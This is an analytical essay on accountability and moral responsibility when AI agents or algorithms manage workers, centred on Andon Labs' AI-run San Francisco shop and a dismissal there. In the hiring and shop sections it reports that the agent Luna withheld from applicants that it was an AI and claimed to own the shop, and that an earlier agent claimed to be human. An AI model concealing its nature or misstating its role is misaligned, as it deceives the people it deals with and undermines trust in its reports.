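# AI Management Without Human Managers: Accountability, Responsibility and Human Oversight

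## What it means for a manager to be accountable

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, including hiring, scheduling, allocating tasks, setting pay, evaluating, disciplining and dismissing. Much of this software applies fixed rules and uses no artificial intelligence. AI agents are newer systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as sending messages, spending money or signing orders. A few firms have begun trials of agents as managers. Both technologies raise the question of whether a workplace, or a whole company, where no human makes the decisions can meet the standards of accountability that people apply to human managers.

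A much-quoted page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traced the image, as far as he could tell, to a February 2017 tweet whose author said the page came from internal training in 1979. The page had reportedly been found among a father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this is only weak evidence against its authenticity, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The only evidence for the page's origin is therefore one image and the word of the person who posted it. The merit of the argument does not depend on whether the page is authentic.

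According to the IBM line, computers must not make management decisions because they cannot be held accountable. This follows only if we add the premise that whoever makes a management decision must be the one who answers for it. A weaker premise is that somebody must answer for every management decision. That would allow a computer to decide, as long as a person or a company stood behind the decision and could really answer for it. Human organisations often work this way, as when a minister answers to parliament for a civil servant she has never met. A critic of the IBM line can therefore either deny that computers are beyond accountability, or accept that they are and hold someone else accountable for their decisions. The second option looks more promising, but it depends on what it takes to answer for a decision that one did not make.

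### Accountability as a relation

People can disagree about the IBM line without noticing that they mean different things by "accountability". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition that scholars can check against actual practice. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which is whoever calls for the account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public bodies, especially those of the European Union, but the definition also fits a manager in a private firm. Her forums are her boss, the auditors and, if she dismisses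 someone unlawfully, a court.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a consequence, even if no one imposes it, distinguishes giving an account from merely passing on information. The consequence can be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum may impose it. For example, an ombudsman exposes bad administration but leaves it to parliament to act.

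This rules out transparency and control, which are often mistaken for accountability where software is concerned. An operator who can read a system's logs has transparency, which Bovens treats only as a precondition of accountability, because open records do not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. An operator who can retrain the system or switch it off has control, which can work entirely through orders and incentives, without anyone having to justify anything. It is uncertain whether the AI system itself could be the actor. Today's systems can produce explanations and justifications and respond to questions, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one of them to be under an obligation or to face a consequence. This uncertainty also matters for prevention. Accountability comes after the act, but Bovens points out that actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their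 conduct beforehand, and it is an open question whether software does anything comparable.

Accountability also differs from moral responsibility and from liability. People are morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. For example, a bakery owner may have to pay when her driver knocks down a cyclist, even if she trained him well. A manager who humiliates her staff without breaking the law deserves blame but may not be liable. A manager can also give her board a full account of a poor quarter, answer its questions and keep her job without being either blameworthy or liable. Philosophers disagree about whether AI decisions create responsibility gaps, where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions. Whether or not such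 gaps exist, a court may be able to make a company pay for the harm.

Even without AI, a forum often struggles to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. He says a forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He considers judging individuals the most morally adequate approach, while treating the organisation as the actor means the forum need not identify anyone. Software involves more people, both at the developer that built it and at the deployer, the organisation that put it to work. If it also replaces the manager, a forum can still turn to the company, and to whoever sits at the top if anyone does. But it can no longer call the individual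 who weighed the particular case, because no individual weighed it.

Taking the relation apart in this way gives five questions to put to any management decision:

1. Who holds the authority to take it? An actor cannot answer for conduct that was never in its power.
2. Whose act is it? Because of the many hands, the one who decides and the one to whom the law attributes the decision may differ.
3. Who can explain it, and justify it as well as describe it?
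4. Who can contest it, and before whom? The worker is seldom the forum herself, but a right to contest lets her set one in motion.
5. Who bears the consequences if it was wrong?

With a human manager, people rarely need to separate these questions. She had the authority, she acted for the firm, she can explain the decision, the worker can take the matter to her or her superiors, and both her job and the firm's money are at stake. Without her, the answers can involve several different parties.

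### Where the person stands

How widely a manager's accountability is spread among different people depends on how much of the decision the firm has handed to the AI. Sometimes the AI recommends and a person decides, as when software ranks job applicants and a recruiter picks. Sometimes the AI decides and a person can veto, as when next week's rota goes out on Friday unless a supervisor stops it. In other cases the decision takes effect before anyone sees it, and human review comes afterwards, if at all.

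These arrangements are distinct on paper but blur in practice. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The clinicians still made the final call and treated the software as an assistant. Bank staff had to explain loan refusals to customers even though an automated underwriting system had produced them. Some of the systems that scheduled or steered people's work formally only made recommendations, but everyone expected workers to follow them. The paper calls the resulting pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI. A sample of 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, cannot show how common this is, but the interviews do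 show that a firm can name a person as responsible for a decision that no person made.

### A courier loses his contract overnight

Suppose a delivery firm uses software to manage its couriers. At two in the morning, the system registers that a courier named Marek has fallen below the required rate of on-time deliveries, ends his contract and locks his account. He finds out when he tries to log in at seven, and nobody at the firm has looked at the case.

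Although the story is invented, its set-up is ordinary. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) cites the American delivery company DoorDash, which has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. He writes that algorithms in the app already handle hiring, evaluation, pay and firing on such platforms, and he expects companies with no employees to follow.

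The first question is who had authority over the decision to end Marek's contract. No employee made that decision, but somebody decided that the system could end contracts, and somebody chose the threshold. If the firm can name those people, there was an indirect human decision, about couriers in general. If an outside vendor supplied the software with the function already switched on, and nobody at the firm ever considered it, there may not have been even an indirect decision.

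Marek had a contract with the firm, so the firm would struggle to argue that a notice from its own system was someone else's act. Responsibility is harder to settle where liability depends on what the firm knew. Suppose Marek had reported an injury through the app the week before, and the report was stored in a database but no human read it. It would be difficult to say whether the firm knew about the injury.

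The system's explanation can include Marek's rate of 88 per cent and the minimum of 90, but these figures only describe the decision and do not justify it. He will want to know why the minimum is 90, why the week of his injury counted, and why he got no warning first. A support worker can read him the figures but had no part in those choices. If the system used a score from a machine-learning model instead of a simple rate, she may not even be able to give him the figures that determined the decision.

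Whether Marek can contest the decision depends on where he rides and for whom. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a law on work that people get through apps, bans firing by algorithm, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) add in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the directive's safeguards, including review of automated decisions, cover only platform work. If Marek were an ordinary employee of a haulage company, he would have to rely on other laws, which cover such software unevenly.

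So far, only Marek has suffered consequences. He has no income this morning. The software has no wages or career to lose. The firm may have to compensate him if he brings a claim and wins, but the person who set the threshold may never hear what happened.

If a night supervisor had to approve each termination, Marek would at least have someone to name. But if she confirmed three hundred in a batch, with a few seconds for each and no access to the injury report, she would be in the same position as the bank staff, answerable for a decision she had not really made.

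### How widespread the practice is

The best cross-country figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90 per cent of the mid-level managers surveyed said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for the four European countries was 79 per cent, and the figure for Japan was 40 per cent. These figures are high partly because, as the OECD notes, the definition is broad and includes programs that record working time, with or without AI. Tools closer to Marek's case are much rarer. Across the six countries, 14 per cent of firms had software for sanctioning poor performance, and 23 per cent had software for rewarding good performance.

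Among the same managers, 28 per cent of those who used the tools reported unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. This was the most common concern, narrowly ahead of being unable to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health, each reported by 27 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent said that their firm had some measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, so many of the managers who found accountability unclear presumably worked at firms with such measures.

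Newer figures give some idea of how often no human is involved. They come from a Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU, which the European Commission published in October 2026. Of the companies surveyed, 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management, but that includes firms that use AI only to deal with customers, so the figure is not directly comparable with the OECD's. About 90 per cent of the companies said that people take the decisions, and 2 per cent used fully automated systems, according to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* gives the 2 per cent as a share of decisions, which seems less likely because the respondents were companies describing themselves.

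A commercial poll from the United States points the other way. In July 2026, ResumeTemplates, a CV template company, surveyed 1,000 managers at firms with more than 500 employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* (2026) reports that 59 per cent used AI in layoff decisions, and that 43 per cent of those had let a system finalise one without human review, which would be about a quarter of everyone polled. A commercial poll like this should be treated with considerable caution, but its result need not contradict the European one. The European companies described their general practice, while the American managers reported whether they had ever let a system finalise a layoff without review. A company can truthfully say that its people make the decisions even if some of its managers occasionally leave one to AI.

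## What AI managers do today and what people still do for them

People took part in nearly every step of the best-documented real dismissal by an AI agent, unlike in Marek's invented case, where software ended a contract without any human involvement. The dismissal happened at Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, snacks and branded merchandise. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, opened the shop on 1 April 2026 with an agent named Luna as manager. In a post on 14 August titled *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, Andon Labs disclosed that Luna had dismissed an employee for repeated lateness, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

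Andon Labs called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human, though whether that is right depends on what counts as a boss. *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a report in the Russian magazine Профиль, points out that automated dismissals had happened before, especially among temporary workers under algorithmic management. This case was new because a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, held the manager's job.

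### The shop and the people behind it

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line, security cameras and the card. Some of its choices suggest that nobody was checking them closely. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale, and it picked a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront.

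*On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. The Board appears to be Andon Labs' staff. The post replied to sceptics on an internet forum, one of whom had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's. An agent's description of its own independence cannot replace those logs, although the claim is plausible for routine matters such as orders and rotas.

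The legal and financial commitments belong to people and their companies. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, formally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. The shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns, although Luna claims on Andon Market's website to own the shop. An automated monitor continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab if Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through Slack, and one of them, Leah Stamm, was Luna's main human contact. Such a monitor probably catches forbidden actions better than omissions, and much of the trouble with Luna came from things it failed to do.

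Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI store manager, the authority to sell but gave the shop's employees none, so nobody in the shop could make a sale when Luna was unavailable. *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, 2026) describes a shop without price tags, where customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost. When two doctors from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty was not authorised to take payment in any form. It took the doctors about two weeks of emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

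### How the dismissal came about

The shop had no basic rules for employees when Andon Labs asked Luna about them. Luna then immediately wrote a handbook, including an attendance rule whose terms it chose itself. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness after a warning could lead to reduced hours or dismissal.

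Luna then lost track of the handbook because it did not look it up in its stored files. An agent has to look up older material this way because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Luna excused the lateness each time. Once, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. Excusing the lateness was in effect a management decision, and it may have made the rule harder to enforce later, since the rule counted only unexcused lateness.

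A person on Andon Labs' staff decided to reopen the matter and asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and reconsidered the employee's record. Applying its own policy to the case for the first time, it proposed a documented verbal warning. It wrote that dismissal was premature because there was "no prior formal step on file", and offered to go further if the lab saw a reason to.

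The staff member then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline and that something seemed to go wrong on every one of the employee's shifts. The staff member also asked Luna to consider "if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that request. Perrigo (2026) reported the exchange for Time from the shop's management logs in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, and The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* relays his findings. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, admitted to Time that the request was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

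Luna received a new fact and a strong hint in the same exchange, so it is unclear from the outcome which one changed its recommendation. The fact was relevant under the handbook, because earlier warnings would justify a more serious step, but the hint should have made no difference. Andon Labs could test which one mattered by repeating the exchange with the fact alone. Luna also had no record of the offline conversations, so it had to take the staff member's word for them.

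People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had suggested a conversation as the best way to break the news, which meant a human would have to hold it. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but that the firing was warranted under the shop's clearly stated policy. It is doubtful that the dismissal followed that policy, because the handbook provided for a written warning first, and Mint and The Indian Express describe only conversations. The reviewers also worked for the same small company as the person who had asked the leading question, so their approval was hardly an independent check.

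Press accounts differ on how much Luna decided on its own. Andon Labs announced that Luna "decided to part ways with an employee", and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* repeated the company's statement that its human managers intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. The Next Web wrote that Luna did not decide on its own, which fits the logs much better. It also wrote that Luna had been issuing progressive warnings for months, but Luna's own message contradicts this. Any warnings the employee received apparently came from people, in the offline conversations.

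Luna wrote the rule and made a recommendation, then changed its recommendation when a person pressed it. People brought up the employee's record, supplied the missing fact, hinted at the answer, approved the dismissal and carried it out. It is more accurate to say that Andon Labs dismissed the employee after consulting an AI than to say that an AI did.

The workers whom Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed remained accountable for outcomes after software had taken over some of the authority. At Andon Market, by contrast, headlines credited an AI with a decision that people had largely made. A less open employer could exploit this kind of misattribution by asking an agent leading questions until it recommended an unpopular dismissal, then presenting the recommendation as impartial. Laws against fully automated dismissal might not help the worker much, because a person would have formally approved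 the decision. Outsiders can see how much people contributed in Luna's case only because the logs became public, and an ordinary employer would have little reason to publish them.

Профиль reports that the dismissed employee did not answer Time's request for comment and remains anonymous by agreement with Andon Labs. Everything known about the alleged misconduct therefore comes from the employer and its software. The allegations include lateness, offline conversations and, according to TechFeed, buying snacks on the company card.

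### Whether another model would have decided differently

Sources also disagree about which model Luna was using. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Mint and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, which was in the best position to know, said on X that Luna was running Opus 4.8 at the time. The sources probably disagree because Luna had changed models. SFist (2026) reported in April, when the shop opened, that Luna used Sonnet 4.6. By the time of an incident in July, it was running on a third model, Claude Fable 5.

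So Luna ran on at least three models in about four months. The model that conducted the job interviews was probably not the one that recommended the dismissal. If someone had asked Luna in August why it hired this employee, a different model would have had to generate the answer from whatever records the earlier one left. Human managers also forget things, but when one is replaced, people can normally tell that someone else has taken over.

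Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario with seven frontier models to check how far the result depended on the model, and reported that most would have done the same as Opus 4.8. If the models started with the staff member's leading question as well as the report of earlier conversations, their agreement mainly shows that they respond similarly to a strong hint. It would be little evidence of whether any of them would have chosen dismissal unprompted. A replay of the final decision also cannot show whether another model would have noticed the pattern of lateness sooner, which Luna had failed to do.

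The July incident gives a little evidence on that point. One of the staff warned Luna to expect a delay of 30 minutes, sent no further message and did not open the shop until 91 minutes after the start of the shift. Luna, now running on Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue". News Anyway places the incident after the firing, so Luna was still lenient after the lab had made it reread its own rules and changed its model. This is a single incident, and one late morning is much less serious than 17.

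Petersson does not expect the leniency to last. He told Time that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and to follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. If he is right, the lenient models at Andon Market will be a poor guide to how later models treat workers.

### Hiring, pay and losses

Luna had more independence when it hired people than when it dismissed one. It advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed about 20 applicants in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes, with its camera off. It offered some of them jobs after a single call. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It explained that saying so in the job listing would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. When one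 applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna said that it was an AI and had no face.

Luna hired three people, apparently including the one it later dismissed. That fits the lab's conclusion that AI bosses are quick to hire, but human managers also make bad hires after short interviews, and three employees are too few to estimate how often Luna would. The interviews show that applicants can go through an entire selection process without knowing that no human is assessing them, so they would have no reason to question how they were assessed.

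The pay difference between women and men is better supported than most of the stories about the shop, but it involves only three people. Barmann cites Heather Knight, a New York Times reporter who visited in April and found that the two women Luna had hired earned two dollars an hour less than the one man. SUCCESS, a business magazine, repeats the figure without naming a source, so it isn't independent confirmation. Luna's explanation was that the man had more retail experience. That may be true, and experience is a common reason for higher pay, but checking it would mean comparing the three applications and asking whether Luna would have given a woman with the same experience the same rate. Andon Labs had promised its workers "fair wages", and as their legal employer it would have to defend the difference if one of the women complained.

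The shop has made sales but no profit. Its account held $100,000 in March and $61,186 five months later. Petersson told Time that Luna's management style and business decisions had contributed to the losses. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Luna's decisions led directly to significant financial harm. The balance alone does not support that. It fell by $38,814, which is close to five months' rent of $37,500. If the rent comes out of this account, sales must have covered almost all the other costs. If it does not, Luna lost a similar sum on stock and other costs. New shops often lose money in their first months, and the founders had said from the start that they did not expect this one to be lucrative.

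### What the staff said

Felix Carson, who works at the shop, agreed with Petersson that a human manager would probably have acted sooner. Asked whether he expected AI managers to become common, he told Time, "I would at least hope not." According to Профиль, he also called the work disgusting and said he was there because he needed a job. An employee who spoke anonymously to Pirate Wires was much more relaxed, calling it "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity". Luna's failure to make money troubled him more than the dismissal of an unreliable colleague. The staff is so small that these accounts come from only one or two people, who were still working for Andon Labs when they spoke to journalists.

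Luna did sometimes intervene in daily work. SUCCESS reports that it saw on security footage that an employee was checking a phone during a quiet hour, and updated the handbook in response. When the employee it later dismissed sent a message about leaving the shop mid-shift, Luna ordered the employee to turn around at once. It then checked the door camera and reported to the Board that the shop was empty and open. These two episodes suggest a narrower limit than The Next Web's claim that every decision of consequence so far has followed a human prompt. Luna reacted quickly, and sometimes harshly, when a message or a camera image alerted it to a problem. It did much worse when it had to put together many small incidents over several weeks, which is a large part of managing people fairly.

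Cameras could catch an employee's minor lapse within minutes, but chronic lateness went unaddressed until someone at the lab intervened. A worker would have learned more about the real rules from watching the lab than from reading Luna's handbook.

### Smaller trials and larger plans

Andon Labs had first worked with agents on simpler businesses. In Project Vend, a joint trial with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. During the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The researchers still concluded, in a passage Perrigo quoted in an earlier Time report, that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because an AI only has to match human performance at a lower cost.

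For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it new tools. According to The Next Web, these included software for tracking customers and stock, and the trial expanded to New York and London. Revenue rose and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Because the models, instructions and tools all changed, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

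A version at the Wall Street Journal added an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, above the agent that ran the vending kiosk. The kiosk agent initially needed human approval for its purchases but was later given more freedom. According to Futurism, the people in charge ended the trial after three weeks because it had gone so badly. Evidently, an AI superior was not enough to keep the kiosk running well. A later agent, Vendo, resisted pressure better. When about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick it in 2026, it refused to order firearms and rejected a forged letter that invoked senior staff, Fortune (2026) reports. However, that was a short demonstration, while the Journal's trial lasted weeks.

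These vending agents dealt with customers and suppliers and had no human employees to manage. Petersson told Fortune that agents do better in simpler operations, and that the San Francisco shop and the lab's café in Stockholm are messier. Success with a vending machine is therefore weak evidence that an agent can manage staff. Even the vending results partly reflect human work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that its network was small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand, and that its agents had made no meaningful profit despite regular intervention. A firm with thousands of employees could not watch its AI managers that closely without hiring many of the people the AI was supposed to replace.

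Andon Labs also has an interest in what these trials seem to show. Its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, carries the slogan "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and describes a plan to build organisations that run without them. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, the founders give a more cautious reason. They believe such businesses are coming regardless, and would rather run the first ones themselves while monitoring every interaction. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. Announcing a historic first dismissal certainly brought publicity, but the company also disclosed the lost handbook, and Petersson admitted to Time both the leading question and the losses. These admissions make Luna look less capable, so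 they are more credible than the claim that Luna decided to fire someone.

A trial in one shop can show that an agent can do certain tasks and fail in certain ways, but not how often either would happen elsewhere. Andon Labs did not run a second shop under a human manager, so the view that a human would have fired the employee sooner remains an opinion, even though Carson shares it. The trial also does not show how an AI manager would treat people whose employer needed the shop to make money and had no researchers on call.

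Under a plan from July 2026, the company Skyfall AI intends to buy a business and give an AI authority over it, which would come closer to answering that question. An existing business would presumably come with customers, debts and employees who took their jobs under human managers and never agreed to join an experiment. The results would still be hard to interpret unless the new owners recorded every time they prompted, corrected or overruled the AI.

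## Whether anyone is morally responsible when an AI decides

People prompted, approved and carried out the dismissal at Andon Market, so there is somebody to praise or blame for it. Nobody looked at Marek's record, but whoever set the 90 per cent minimum could foresee that couriers who fell below it would lose their work.

Suppose, however, that the firm replaces the fixed rule with an AI agent and tells it to keep deliveries on time at the lowest cost. The agent finds in past records that couriers who report an injury are often late in the following weeks. When Marek reports his injury, the agent ends his contract the same night. Nobody at the firm wanted this or thought of it. Marek has suffered a wrong, but it is difficult to say who wronged him.

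### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. Slightly tidied up, the argument is:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system makes a decision, nobody has that control or foresight.
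3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

This conclusion amounts to a responsibility gap only if somebody ought to be responsible for this kind of harm. Nobody is responsible for a lightning strike, for example, and we don't think anybody should be. Some of the most interesting replies are objections to the premise that somebody ought to be responsible when an AI causes harm.

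The requirement of control and foresight is the least controversial part. For Matthias, it means that the person knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has real alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the person must have had some influence on the event, and that computers can obscure the link between what people did and what eventually happened.

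With ordinary machines, we can usually use this requirement to decide whom to blame. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular failure.

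Matthias describes how programmers lose control in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test how it behaves. If the system also learns while in use, it does so by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. An agent may also act far from its maker, who might hear of a mistake only much later. Matthias denies that good statistics solve the problem, because nobody can work out what a particular lift will do today from the fact that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best.

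AI agents built on language models only partly fit this description. The model usually stays the same while the agent is in use, although the agent's notes and instructions change. So a firm can test the same model many times before giving it any authority, which is impossible with a lift that keeps learning. But tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and Luna still lost track of its own handbook.

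The argument is also difficult to apply to management. Matthias says that human supervision is sometimes impossible in principle and sometimes impossible "for economic reasons". A Mars vehicle may have to steer itself because radio signals take too long. Marek's firm could have paid a supervisor to read his injury report, but chose to save her wages. It seems odd to excuse the firm for lacking control that it chose to give up.

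### From weapons to managers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) develops the argument in the context of war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom we should try for the crime. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and in any case they built it to make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk by using the aircraft, as she does when she fires artillery that may miss. But the more autonomously the weapon chooses its targets, Sparrow argues, the less fair it is to blame her for its choice.

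The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that something can be morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering that would move us to sympathy or remorse if it turned out to be undeserved. Locking up a robot or docking its wages would not be enough to count as punishment. A robot that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

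*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, objects that a machine cannot be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without being responsible itself. Unless the weapon genuinely decides, the responsibility stays with people. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a good answer. Children make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they do not understand the moral weight of those decisions well enough to bear full responsibility. The comparison does not establish that any software is in the same position. Sparrow himself thought the weapons of his time were closer to artillery, and he left open how autonomous later ones would be.

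The premise that somebody ought to be responsible is also stronger in war than at work. Sparrow argues that respect for enemies requires someone to take responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. A dismissed worker loses much less, but she has some claim of the same sort, because an employer who ends her livelihood without anyone having considered her case treats her rather like a worn-out part.

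### Blame was getting lost before machines learned

Computers made it hard to assign blame long before they could learn from data. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. A 2022 paper she co-wrote (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues) revisits them for newer systems. One barrier is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also described. Another is that developers dismiss errors as inevitable bugs. People also blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own and profit from software while refusing liability for what it does.

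Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, applies these barriers to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine's behaviour came from code that people had written and could have checked, not from learning, so the loss of control that Matthias describes does not explain why blame was hard to assign.

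Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to find the responsible people, or give them an excuse, but they don't show that no such people exist. Matthias makes the stronger claim that even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible. A firm can easily claim that nobody is responsible when the responsible people are only hard to identify. If three engineers and a vendor each contributed to the agent that dismissed Marek, the firm may say that nobody was responsible for the decision, when in fact several people were careless. The firm can also use Matthias's claim that learning systems must make errors as a new version of the excuse about bugs. Some errors may be unavoidable, but it does not follow that this one was, or that the firm had to use the system where Marek's livelihood was at stake.

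### Four gaps and a wish to punish

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that people have used one name for several problems. It distinguishes four gaps, which the table below applies to the courier firm.

| Gap | What is missing | What it could look like for Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because she intended, knew about or controlled the wrong | Nobody intended or foresaw his dismissal |
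| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to each other | The depot manager works with the agent every day but cannot tell him why it chose him |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum | If a city owned the service, councillors might find that only a private vendor knew the answers |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The engineers think only about delivery times, and nobody asks how the agent will treat injured couriers |

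Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the culpability gap is older than learning machines, since bureaucracies and corporations also produce wrongs that no individual could have predicted or prevented. In their view, AI makes the gap worse by adding contributors and by making the system's reasoning harder to follow. Beyond the moral problem, they fear that people who can always excuse themselves will have less reason to be careful, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

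A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Better explanations would help the depot manager talk to Marek, but they would not make her culpable. Insurance would compensate him without changing what the engineers think about. The active responsibility gap is probably the most important of the four for employers, because it arises before any harm and often leads to the excuse people give afterwards. Nobody at Marek's firm foresaw what the agent would do because nobody thought it was their job to ask, which looks much more like negligence than blameless ignorance.

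In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher described a further problem, which he called the retribution gap. When someone suffers a serious wrong, people want to find and punish the wrongdoer. But a robot is not a fitting target, and the people behind it may not be culpable enough, so there may be no one who deserves the punishment people want. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* identifies this worry as one source of people's horror at military robots.

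The retribution gap could exist even if nobody ought to be punished, because it depends partly on what people want. This makes it dangerous, since a public that wants a culprit may blame whoever was nearest, like the safety driver who, as Elish (2019) reports, faced possible criminal charges after a self-driving car killed someone. A company could avoid such anger by blaming a junior employee. Compensation does not remove the problem, because a person can accept the money and still feel that nobody has been held responsible for the wrong.

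### Taking a risk knowingly

The most natural reply is that the firm knew it was taking a risk. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot foresee which child it will bite, but we still blame him for the bite. On this view, responsibility requires only that people could foresee the kind of harm, not the particular decision. Anyone who gives software the power to end contracts can foresee that it will sometimes end them unfairly. If this is right, the firm has the relevant foresight, and it exercises control when it decides to deploy the system.

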